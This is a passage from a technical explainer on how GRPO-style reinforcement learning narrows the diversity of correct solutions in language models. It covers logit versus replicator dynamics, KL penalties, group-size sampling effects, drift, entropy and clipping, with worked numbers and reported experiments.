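where $u(a)$ is the action's payoff and $\bar u$ the average payoff. The replicator equation corresponds to the same change without the factor $\pi(a)$. That one factor accounts for the disagreement about GRPO. With it, the common solution's logit rises four times as much as the rare one's. Without it, both rise equally.

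The factor arises because gradient ascent moves in the direction of greatest improvement per unit of distance, which depends on how one measures distance. Raising the logit of a 40% solution slightly adds about four times as much expected reward as raising the logit of a 10% solution by the same amount. If equal logit changes count as equal distances, the most efficient step therefore raises the common solution's logit about four times as much. The replicator equation instead uses the Shahshahani metric, under which a given percentage change to a 40% solution's probability adds four times as much squared distance as the same percentage change to a 10% solution's. This offsets the difference in expected reward, so the most efficient step raises both probabilities by the same percentage.

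A third measure of distance, the absolute change in each probability, would narrow the gap. The efficient step would then add the same number of percentage points to every correct solution. Moving 10 points away from the wrong answer would leave it at 0.40 and raise the frequent solution to 0.45 and the rare one to 0.15. The ratio between the two solutions would fall from 4 to 3, although the reward is the same under all three measures.

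This also clarifies how far sampling is responsible for the effect. A common solution appears in more rollouts, but Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the gradient of a log-probability contains a division by the probability, which cancels the sampling frequency on average. They write the expected gradient as

$$\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x)$$

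in which every correct response has the same weight, 1. Frequency comes back in through $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)$, because changing a logit moves the probability of a common response more than that of a rare one.

The same factor slows recovery. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated game of matching pennies in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A learner that uses logit steps has nearly stopped playing tails by the time tails becomes the better choice, so the logit for tails rises slowly. A learner without the factor adapts much faster. For a solution with a probability of 1%, the factor makes the update to its logit a hundred times smaller, however good the solution is.

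### Does an older method really behave differently?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar contrast GRPO with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from 2022 that samples solutions from a model and fine-tunes the model on those that reach the right answer. In their analysis STaR is winner-takes-all. The score they give a correct trace includes the trace's own probability, so the gap grows at the rate

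$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{p_1-p_2}{Z}$$

With the same three responses as before, the common solution scores +0.46, the rare one −0.14 and the wrong answer −0.34. The rare solution's probability falls immediately, although the solution is correct. After a relative step of size 1, its probability is 8.1%, and the gap between the common and rare solutions is 7.3.

This rate has the same form as the logit result for GRPO, where growth is also proportional to $p_1-p_2$. This suggests that much of the contrast between the two methods comes from how the theory represents them. If STaR takes one small gradient step on its correct samples and then draws new ones, its expected gradient is $\nabla\log Z = \nabla Z/Z$. GRPO's is $\nabla Z$ divided by the standard deviation. On a single problem, these gradients point in the same direction, so the two methods would follow the same path at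 different speeds if both used the same measure of distance.

Suppose instead that STaR fine-tunes the model until it perfectly fits a fixed, unlimited set of its own correct solutions. That set contains the two solutions in the ratio 80 to 20, and the fitted model reproduces that ratio, so the gap stays at 4. Winner-takes-all behaviour therefore depends on how training alternates between sampling and updating, not just on learning from correct answers.

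### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The original GRPO objective includes a KL penalty, which makes the optimum unique. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, give the standard solution for a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a fixed advantage $A(y)$ for each response:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{C}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two correct solutions with equal advantages, both $C$ and the exponential cancel from the ratio:

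$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

The optimal policy has exactly the same gap between frequent and rare correct solutions as the reference model. If the reference is the starting policy from the example, rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 0.705 for the frequent correct solution, 0.176 for the rare one and 0.119 for the incorrect one. With a much weaker penalty, they approach 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The frequent solution is four times as likely as the rare one in both cases. Fan and colleagues also prove that every correct solution is at least as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference model.

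The penalty does not protect rare solutions at the start of training, because the policy is then identical to the reference model and both the penalty and its gradient are zero. The first logit step therefore raises the gap to 4.65, just as it does without a penalty. The penalty begins to pull the gap back only once the policy has moved away from the reference model.

With the original setting, $\beta=0.04$, the pull is weak. At the 90% row of the table above, it slows growth from 0.244 to 0.232, about 5%, assuming the penalty is computed exactly over the three responses. An exact optimiser would eventually return to a gap of 4, because the optimum is the only policy that gives all three responses nonzero probability and has a penalised gradient of zero. A run that stops earlier can have a much wider gap than the theorem about the optimum implies.

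Lochab and colleagues cite Gai and colleagues (2025), who found that training with a KL penalty can still amplify imbalances among the base model's correct solutions. This is consistent with the formula, which describes where ideal training would finish. The formula doesn't apply to recipes that omit the penalty, such as DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Without the penalty, the objective again has the same value however probability is split among correct solutions.

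The best policy under the penalty also keeps any bias the reference model had towards particular methods. If the reference model produces one method 99 times as often as another, so does the best policy. The penalty therefore preserves diversity only in a limited sense, because it can keep an even split even but doesn't make an uneven one more balanced.

### Which model is closer to a neural network?

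Neither theory describes an actual language model, which has logits only for the next token, not for each solution, and computes them from weights that all solutions share. Two pieces of evidence still favour the logit model over the replicator equation.

GRPO computes its gradient through the softmax, as ordinary policy-gradient methods do, which adds a factor of probability that the replicator equation doesn't have. To match the replicator equation, Hennes and colleagues built an update called NeuRD, which skips the gradient through the final softmax layer. NeuRD significantly outperformed ordinary policy gradient on three card games (Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel), including in versions that used function approximation, where a model such as a neural network represents the policy. If networks trained by policy gradient already followed the replicator equation, this change should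 have made little difference. However, the games are much simpler than mathematical reasoning, and the experiments measured quality of play, not the gap between equally good strategies.

The other evidence comes from Barzdukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model almost always chose Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, which had the same content.

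Reinforcement learning changed how often the model used each behaviour it already had, much as if each had its own adjustable weight. This supports treating a whole form of response as one unit, at least when its opening words identify it. But Alice and Bob earned unequal rewards in training, so the experiment tested whether better-rewarded behaviours come to dominate, not whether a more common behaviour extends its lead over an equally rewarded one.

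Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, makes the comparison less clear. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If every solution had its own logit and the gradients were exact, Adam would largely cancel the factor of probability. The common solution's gradient is four times as large, but Adam would divide it by a number that is also four times as large. Both logits would therefore rise by about the same amount, and the gap would stay near 4, as in the replicator model.

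In a real network, most weights affect both common and rare solutions. Adam rescales each weight's combined gradient, so it cannot correct for how common a solution is. It may also weaken the slowdown near perfect accuracy, because it enlarges gradients that have become consistently small. For a network trained with Adam, the logit model is probably the better guide to the direction of the effect, but its numbers are not reliable predictions. This is an inference from how Adam works, and no theorem covers the case.

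The earlier approximation for traces that never repeat shows what a proof would have to establish. Write $\kappa$ for a solution form's excess alignment, $k_{\text{same}}-k_{\text{other}}$, and let it differ from form to form. If alignment between different forms is the same for every pair, the gap between a common form $a$ and a rare form $b$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}\approx\eta\,A^+\,\big(\pi_a\kappa_a-\pi_b\kappa_b\big)$$

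If both forms have the same $\kappa$, the gap widens, as in the logit result. The gap stays constant only if $\kappa$ is inversely proportional to frequency, so a form a quarter as common would need to be four times as responsive to its own reinforcement. If the rare form were more responsive than that, the gap would narrow. Neither the logit theorem nor the replicator model gives $\kappa$ for a trained network, and its value may differ between models, problems and stages of the same training run.

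## What does sampling only a few attempts add?

A solution with a 5% probability appears an average of 0.4 times in a group of eight rollouts. Any one group either includes it or doesn't, so small groups add chance to the feedback between how common a solution is and how much credit it receives.

They hardly change the average update. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the expected change in the logit of a correct solution $i$ is

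$$\mathbb E[\Delta z_i]=\eta\,\frac{G-1}{G}\,(1-Z)\,\pi_i$$

For groups of eight, this is 7/8 of the value with unlimited samples, because the training program compares each rollout's reward with a mean that includes it. This factor is the same for every correct solution, so small groups do not, on average, move credit from rare solutions to common ones, whether or not the program divides by the standard deviation. If small groups harm diversity, the harm must come from variation around the average.

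### How often a group misses a rare solution

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) calculates how often a group changes the model but contains none of a chosen set of rare correct solutions. Let $Z$ be the probability that an answer is correct, as before, and $\tau$ the probability that it is correct and belongs to the rare set.

The chance that none of the $G$ rollouts belongs to the rare set is $(1-\tau)^G$. Some of these groups teach the model nothing because all their rewards are equal. The rollouts are all correct, but outside the rare set, with probability $(Z-\tau)^G$, and all wrong with probability $(1-Z)^G$. Subtracting both cases gives

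$$P(\text{miss})=(1-\tau)^G-(Z-\tau)^G-(1-Z)^G$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts and uses a rare correct method in 5% of them, so that $Z=0.5$ and $\tau=0.05$.

| Group size | No update (all right or all wrong) | Update that includes the rare method | Update that misses it | Share of updates that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 90% |
| 5 | 6% | 21% | 72% | 77% |
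| 8 | 1% | 33% | 66% | 66% |
| 16 | 0% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| 32 | 0% | 81% | 19% | 19% |

The chance of a miss rises and then falls because group size has two opposite effects. A larger group is less likely to be unanimous, so it produces an update more often, but it is also more likely to contain the rare method. The first effect is stronger up to five rollouts, and the second is stronger beyond that. With a method ten times as rare ($\tau=0.005$), the peak is higher and comes later. Groups of eight miss this method 95% of the time, and groups of 32 miss it 85% of the time.

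This may explain why researchers give conflicting advice about group size. *It Takes Two* (2025) says two rollouts per prompt are enough, while *BroRL* (2025) recommends large groups. Plyusov and colleagues, who cite both papers, think either choice can preserve rare solutions. In at least half of all pairs, both rollouts are right or both are wrong, so the pair doesn't change the model. Large groups usually include the rare solutions. Sizes in between, which are common because rollouts take a lot of compute, update the model often but tend to miss rare solutions.

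However, pairs preserve rare solutions better only if the number of groups stays the same, in which case using smaller groups also means less training. When a pair does produce an update, it nearly always misses the rare method, as the last column shows. With 32 rollouts on a problem, the expected number of updates that miss the method is about 7.2 if the rollouts are divided into pairs, 2.6 with groups of eight and 0.2 with a single group of 32.

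### What a miss costs

A miss is not in itself a bias against the rare method, because the groups that include the method make up for it on average. Take the same problem, with a common correct method at 45%, the rare one at 5% and a single wrong answer at 50%. Two groups of eight each contain four correct rollouts, but only one of them includes the rare method. With a step size of 1, the update has these effects:

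| Group | Common method | Rare method | Head-tail gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 45.0% | 5.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 common, 4 wrong | 67.7% | 4.6% | 14.8 |
| 3 common, 1 rare, 4 wrong | 64.5% | 5.6% | 11.6 |
| Unlimited samples | 66.5% | 5.0% | 13.4 |

If the sampled attempts don't include the rare method, it loses some probability even though its logit hasn't changed, because the common method gains more than the wrong answer loses. If they do include it, it gains probability, but the gap between it and the common method still widens. The result with unlimited samples lies between these two cases.

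Plyusov and colleagues tested how such updates accumulate in a simulation based on the one in *BroRL*. The policy was a softmax over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. One correct action started with a probability of about 0.047% and the other correct actions with about 0.0063% each, for a total of about 63%. They trained this policy for 1,000 steps at group sizes from 2 to 131,072, with four random seeds per size. They tracked the total probability of correct actions and how much of each correct action's initial probability remained. The second measure is 1 if no correct action has fallen below its starting probability and close to 0 if a few actions hold nearly all the probability.

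Total correct probability rose at every group size. The surviving share was high for the smallest groups, which learned slowly, and for the largest, but it fell sharply for those in between. The share stayed near 1 throughout only with groups of 131,072, which is more than the number of actions. At that size, the chance of missing an ordinary correct action is below 0.1% according to the formula. The same pattern appeared over 50,000 steps with a learning rate ten times lower.

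The simulation confirms that accuracy can rise while most correct solutions lose probability, and that medium-sized groups can be the worst. Its numbers don't carry over to language models, as Plyusov and colleagues point out, because the boundaries depend on the starting distribution. Its update also follows the gradient of each sampled action's probability, whereas GRPO's first update after sampling follows the gradient of the log-probability. Under GRPO, the logit of an unsampled action doesn't change, but in the simulation it falls whenever the sampled correct actions are, on average, more probable than the sampled wrong ones. At the start, they are about 20 times as probable or more. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how much probability rare solutions lose when a group misses them.

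### Drift between equally good solutions

Chance can also create a gap between solutions that start out equally likely. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of using each of two correct methods and a 50% chance of failing. In a group of eight attempts, the two methods appear equally often only about 20% of the time. In most other groups, one method gets more credit than the other by luck.

It is possible to calculate the size of this effect for two equally likely methods that account for all correct answers. If $m$ rollouts are correct, the difference between the two counts has a variance of $m$, and each correct rollout carries an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$. Multiplying the variance by the square of the advantage leaves $G-m$, the number of failures. The typical random change in the logarithm of the ratio between the methods is therefore about

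$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-Z}{G}}$$

per update. For groups of eight, this is $0.25\,\eta$ at 50% accuracy and $0.11\,\eta$ at 90%. Groups of 32 halve both figures. The random movement stops when the model is always right.

Two models of GRPO updates differ on what happens after one reasoning path gains a lead by chance. The lead tends to grow in the logit model, but in the replicator model it stays the same until chance changes it again.

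The first case resembles genetic drift. In the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, the population size stays fixed, and each individual inherits its type from a random member of the previous generation. A type that leaves no offspring disappears permanently, so without new mutations a single type eventually takes over, which biologists call fixation. If no type has an advantage, each type's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the population.

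Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO with a Pólya urn instead. In a standard urn, someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. But each new ball is a smaller part of a growing total, so the share of each colour settles rather than reaching 0 or 1. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the final share of red is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The urn is a good illustration of how early luck can have lasting effects, but it does not explain the collapse onto a single solution.

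Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe the random part of GRPO training with a Wright–Fisher-type equation in which noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. They simulated a policy over 12 traces, of which eight were correct and belonged to three strategies, and four were wrong. They counted a run as fixated once one trace held at least 75% of the probability and one strategy at least 90%. With 16 samples per update, the median run reached this point after about 4,700 steps. With 64 samples, no run reached it within the experiment's 5,000 steps. This fits the theory, in which four times as many samples should make fixation take roughly four times as long.

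But the experiment is poor evidence for pure drift. The researchers' "theoretical" update rule gives every correct trace a GRPO score of 1, whatever the batch contains, so it cannot produce random drift. They also ran a rule that samples groups and updates logits. The fixation times seem most likely to come from this second rule, in which case they reflect the systematic growth of common solutions as well as chance.

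The toy policy of Lochab and colleagues, with 20 possible outputs and three correct ones, allows a clearer comparison. They trained it for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each:

- From an equal split, one correct output took over in every run. The first output won three times and the other two once each.
- From a mild imbalance, with 41%, 32% and 27% of the correct probability, the initial leader won all five runs.
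- From a 4:2:1 split, the leader also won all five.

The first result shows that collapse does not require an initial preference. The second indicates that drift is not the main force in this simulation. Under drift alone, each output's chance of winning would equal its initial share, so the leader would win five out of five only about 1% of the time. When the outputs were tied, chance apparently determined which one won, and frequency-dependent reinforcement drove the collapse.

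Even then, one output had not completely taken over after 300 steps. The entropy of the distribution over correct outputs had fallen to about 32% of its maximum when training started from the mild imbalance, and to about 16% when it started from the strong one. If the other two correct outputs were equally likely, the most common one would have about 91% of the probability among correct outputs in the first case and 96% in the second.

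Drift is probably slower in a language model than in these simulations. Lochab and colleagues trained their models with 64 problems in each batch and eight rollouts per problem. A general habit, such as a preference for algebra over geometry, is therefore shaped by up to 512 rollouts in each update, and much of the random variation averages out. A preference that concerns only one problem depends on just eight rollouts at a time, but it has little time to drift because each problem came up only twice in the run.

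Repeating a run with different random seeds could help separate drift from frequency-dependent reinforcement. If drift dominates, runs from the same base model should often end up favouring different methods, whereas if reinforcement dominates, they should mostly favour the method that was most common at the start.

### Noise over long runs

The drift argument so far gives each solution its own logit. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, extend it to models with shared parameters. They begin with a model that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on all of them, right or wrong. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response. The expected update is zero because every response gets the same reward, but any particular sample still moves the parameters a little.

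Huang and colleagues prove that this noise lowers the expected entropy of the responses, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. To see why, suppose a model is evenly split between two solutions, and a random step is equally likely to move it to 60–40 or 40–60. The average probability of each solution is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. If the next step from 60–40 is equally likely to lead to 70–30 or back to 50–50, the average entropy falls again, to 0.652. A single step can restore diversity, but on average such steps do not fully offset the ones that reduce it.

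If the reward is reversed, so that every response gets −1, the theorem still predicts a fall in average entropy, because the expected update is still zero and the variance is not. This prediction is more surprising, since training now pushes down common responses most often, which should make the distribution more even. For average entropy to fall, entropy would have to rise in most steps and drop sharply in a few. Huang and colleagues report observing such sharp drops.

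The theorem's concavity condition holds for two solutions with separate logits only until one of them has about 82% of the probability. Beyond that point, small random changes to the logits that average zero slightly raise the expected entropy. The theorem can therefore account for the early loss of an even balance, but in this simple case it does not explain why one solution would take nearly all the probability.

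GRPO's expected update is not zero either, so the proof does not apply to it directly. The evidence that accumulated noise matters in reinforcement learning is indirect. Huang and colleagues found that, as their account predicts, entropy fell less when training used advantages, which reduce the variance of the update. The runs still eventually reached similar rewards on the training problems. However, some ways of calculating advantages, including GRPO's, also change the size of the updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

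### Why rare solutions seldom recover

Once a solution has become rare, it has few chances to gain credit in small groups. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight. If its probability stays the same, it has a 15% chance of appearing at least once over two passes through the training problems, as in the language-model experiments of Lochab and colleagues. Plyusov and colleagues trained for ten passes, which raises the chance to 55% with groups of eight and 96% with groups of 32.

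A solution whose probability has fallen far below $1/G$ can still recover. It can gain probability even when it isn't sampled, as in the earlier example of a common mistake, and it receives full credit whenever it is sampled. A language model can also relearn a method from other problems on which the method is still common, because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. Lochab and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the loss irreversible, on the argument that such a solution receives practically no gradient and can only decline.

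Recovery is still slow, and larger groups do not remove a rare solution's disadvantage. A larger group is more likely to contain the solution, but each appearance then counts for a smaller part of the update.

### Does group size have the predicted effect in a language model?

Plyusov and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 39,202 mathematics problems with five group sizes. They drew 1,024 solutions to each problem in six mathematics benchmarks to estimate pass@1 and pass@256. They also took 1,263 correct traces that had especially low probability under the original model and measured how much further their probability fell under each trained model. The last column gives this change as the average increase in negative log-probability per token, so a higher number means a larger drop in probability.

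| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Loss on rare correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Accuracy on a single attempt improved steadily with group size, while pass@256 fell until groups of eight and then partly recovered. The loss on rare traces rose until groups of eight and then partly fell back. A loss of 0.68 means that the typical token in these traces kept about half its original probability, compared with 83% after training with pairs. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, pass@256 also fell, from 67.3 with pairs to about 56 with groups of eight and 16, then rose to 61.7 with groups of 32.

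The shape agrees with the missed-solution formula, but it is easy to get this agreement by choosing $\tau$ to fit. With $\tau=0.05$, as in the first example, predicted misses peak at groups of five and are lower for groups of 32 than for pairs, yet pairs preserved rare traces much better in the experiment. With $\tau=0.005$, predicted misses peak at groups of eight, and groups of 32 fall between pairs and groups of eight, as they did in the experiment. Nobody measured either probability in the trained model, and both differ between problems and change during training, so Plyusov and colleagues use the formula to describe three regimes but not to predict the boundaries between them.

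Pass@256 also does not directly measure what the formula describes. The formula concerns rare alternatives on a training problem, and losing one would lower pass@256 only if the model needed it on a test problem. Plyusov and colleagues found that pass@k fell even in a maze task with one correct route per maze, where there was no rare alternative to miss. The measurement on rare traces is closer to the theory, but it selects traces by their likelihood, so it may partly reflect the loss of unusual wording.

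The most important complication comes from a run that the researchers included for another purpose, in which they kept groups of eight but lowered the learning rate by about a third. Pass@256 on mathematics rose from 64.1 to 69.2. This recovered 5.1 of the 6.0 points gained with groups of 32, using a quarter as many rollouts. Pass@1 also rose slightly, from 37.3 to 37.8. Outside mathematics, the lower learning rate recovered only 2.0 of the 5.8 points.

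For a given policy, the learning rate doesn't change how many solutions a group of eight misses, so the number of misses alone can't explain the dip. Lower learning rates reduce both the systematic growth of common solutions and the random movement around it. The sweep also has only one reported result per group size, from the checkpoint with the best pass@1, and no measure of variation between training runs. The 11-point difference between pairs and groups of eight is probably too large to be due to the random seed, but the experiment doesn't show that missed solutions caused it.

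## Does the same feedback act on single tokens?

A language model has logits only for the next token, so training can favour a method only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that lead to it. The feedback described for whole solutions also acts on these tokens, but more weakly, because the method's failed attempts push their probabilities down.

### Choosing an opening

Suppose the first word of a solution commits the model to a method. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, derive the push on such an opening, assuming that each opening has its own logit and a fixed success rate. On average, the logit of opening $a$ changes by

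$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi_a\,(s_a-\mu)$$

where $\pi_a$ is the opening's probability, $s_a$ is the share of its attempts that succeed, and $\mu$ is the success rate over all attempts. The table applies this to a model that usually factors, sometimes uses the quadratic formula and occasionally guesses. The last two columns are per unit of step size, for small steps.

| Opening | Probability | Success rate | Change in logit | Change in probability |
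|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 0.70 | 60% | +0.028 | +0.0073 |
| Formula | 0.20 | 60% | +0.008 | −0.0019 |
| Guessing | 0.10 | 20% | −0.036 | −0.0054 |

Factoring and the formula succeed equally often, but factoring's logit rises 3.5 times as much as the formula's because factoring is 3.5 times as common. The formula becomes less likely despite its higher logit, because factoring gains more probability than guessing loses.

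If the model never guessed, both openings would have exactly the average success rate, so training would not make either more or less likely. A difference in frequency between two equally good openings therefore grows only if there is a worse alternative at the same position, or if one opening gains a lead by chance. For whole solutions, failed attempts are the worse alternative, and they are nearly always present.

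### When a model becomes more certain

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when such updates lower the entropy of the next token. If every token in a given context has its own logit, a small step changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a\big)$$

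Here $A_a$ is the average advantage of choosing token $a$, and the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when likely tokens also have high advantage. In the table, the covariance is +0.013, so entropy falls from 0.80 at a rate of 0.013 per unit of step size. If guessing succeeded 90% of the time, the covariance would be −0.010 and entropy would rise.

Reinforcing a likely token or suppressing an unlikely one concentrates the distribution, while the opposite updates spread it out. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so this effect fits a pattern that *EntroPIC* (2025) describes from earlier experiments, in which training on correct samples lowers entropy and training on wrong ones raises it.

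The theorem is about total entropy, not how probability is split between correct solutions. In the earlier example with three responses, one logit step widened the gap between the common and the rare correct solution from 4 to 4.65. The same step raised entropy slightly, from 0.943 to 0.953, because the most likely response was wrong and lost probability.

Cui and colleagues checked their result by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled that of the drop in entropy at each step. However, they treated each whole response as a single action, so they did not test the formula on individual tokens. In a wider set of runs on 11 base models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

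They also fitted a curve, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, that predicts validation performance $R$ from entropy $H$, and concluded that a model trades entropy for performance until the entropy runs out. The curve describes runs without entropy control and is a poor guide for comparing methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that the ranking of several RLVR methods by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best 7B model.

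### The importance ratio

GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by the importance ratio. Park and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop, because a token that has become more likely since sampling gets a larger update. If its probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.33, the ratio makes the next update 10% larger.

This loop is probably weak. Park and colleagues leave clipping out of their derivation, but with the usual limit of 1.2, the ratio can strengthen the push on a token in a correct rollout by at most 20% before clipping removes the push. Each new batch of rollouts resets the ratio to 1. In wrong rollouts, the ratio also counteracts the loop by strengthening the downward push on tokens whose probability has risen.

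The ratio also corrects for the under-representation of tokens that have become likelier since the rollouts were sampled, which happens when training reuses rollouts from a slightly older policy. On average, the corrected update matches the one that fresh samples would give if the advantages were the same. Any remaining preference for common tokens would exist without the ratio.

An ablation by Park and colleagues supports this reading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several versions of the ratio and averaged pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 65.8. ASPO, which inverts the ratio, scored 66.0, so reversing the supposed feedback hardly helped. Their own replacement scored 67.7. It takes the token's probability times the probability left for alternatives, $p(1-p)$, and divides it by its value at sampling time. Its advantage may therefore come from making smaller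 updates to tokens that are close to certain rather than from removing the feedback loop.

### What clipping does to rare tokens

The upper clipping limit allows every successful token the same percentage rise, but this means very different absolute gains. The table compares the usual limit of 1.2 with DAPO's 1.28:

| Probability at sampling | Where the push stops, limit 1.2 | Where the push stops, limit 1.28 |
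|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | never | never |

A token with probability 0.01 can gain at most 0.2 percentage points per batch, while one at 0.50 can gain 10. If both reach their limits, the second is still 50 times as likely as the first, so the relative gap does not widen. But a token above 0.83, as in the last row, cannot rise by a fifth because its probability would exceed 1, so the upper limit restrains rare tokens and never affects dominant ones.

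Clipping slows a rare token's rise but does not prevent it. A token that started at a probability of 0.01 and rose exactly to the limit in every batch would pass 0.50 after 22 batches with a limit of 1.2, and after 16 with a limit of 1.28. The actual climb takes longer because many batches do not contain the token. However, updates to other tokens can carry its probability past the limit, since clipping removes only the token's own gradient. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper limit reduces entropy, while the lower limit, which stops the downward push on tokens in wrong rollouts, increases it.

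*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model trained with the tighter limit ended up with lower entropy at the positions that training changed most. It is less clear whether a looser limit improves accuracy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. With a looser limit, the average rose from 38.6 to 38.8 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 47.2 for a 32B model, although the 32B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 84.2 to 77.2.

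Clipping therefore contributes to narrowing, but it cannot be the main cause. Entropy still fell in the run that Cui and colleagues used to check their theorem, where each update used fresh rollouts and no clipping, so the importance ratio was always 1.

### Do rare tokens not get the largest updates?

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that rare tokens dominate training, which seems to contradict all of this. They prove that the gradient a single token sends back through the network lies between two bounds, both proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. A token at 0.01 therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large as one at 0.90, if both have the same advantage.

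One result bounds the size of a single update, while the other concerns the total effect, which also depends on how often the token appears. Suppose the model reaches the same position 1,000 times, and choosing a certain token there always earns an advantage of +1. The table shows how strongly the token's own appearances push up its logit.

| Token's probability | Push per appearance | Appearances | Total push |
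|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 900 | 90 |

Tokens that are common but not yet dominant receive the most reinforcement overall. The rarest token receives the most each time it appears, but it appears so seldom that it receives the least in total. Nearly certain tokens also receive little in total, because their probability can hardly rise further.

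If a rare token appears in a wrong rollout, its large gradient also lowers its probability. When most unusual choices lead to failure, their large gradients make their probabilities fall faster.

A solution can also be rare even when most of its tokens are likely. Once a model has started to complete the square, for example, most of the following tokens are predictable. Common solutions also contain many unlikely tokens because of their wording. Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, ranked frequent tokens by their average probability. Operators, brackets and variable names were likely, while the unlikely tokens were mostly general words such as "particular" and "location". When they gave unlikely tokens extra weight, accuracy on logic puzzles was about the same as with ordinary GRPO. They did not measure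 the variety of solutions, but the ranking suggests that much of the extra weight went to wording.

Yang and colleagues also found that the sign of a token's advantage does not reliably predict whether its probability rises or falls. In one training step on logic puzzles, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 in successful rollouts became more likely. Updating only tokens below 0.25 changed the probabilities of these confident tokens more than updating the confident tokens themselves did. Updates to one token affect others because all tokens share the same parameters. The experiment used plain gradient descent, whereas most training uses Adam, so the proportions may differ in practice. Even so, the separate-logit formulas are better read as describing a tendency over many updates than as predicting changes to individual tokens.

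### The loss is concentrated at the beginning

Zhou and Li looked for the place in a trace where alternative solutions disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, which is rarely possible in ordinary mathematics. They grouped the solutions by first number and first operator, so that solutions starting with "4 ×" belong to one family.

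They studied two training runs, one with PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and one with GRPO on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They measured variety by solution coverage, the average share of a problem's valid solutions that appear in 320 attempts. This differs from the coverage that pass@k measures.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
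| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Measured from an early checkpoint rather than the untrained model, solution coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run. Before PPO training, fewer than 3% of the model's answers had a valid format, so it found few solutions of any kind. PPO training first tripled solution coverage and then removed nearly all of the gain. The PPO run drew only one rollout per problem, so this kind of narrowing does not depend on comparing rollouts within a group.

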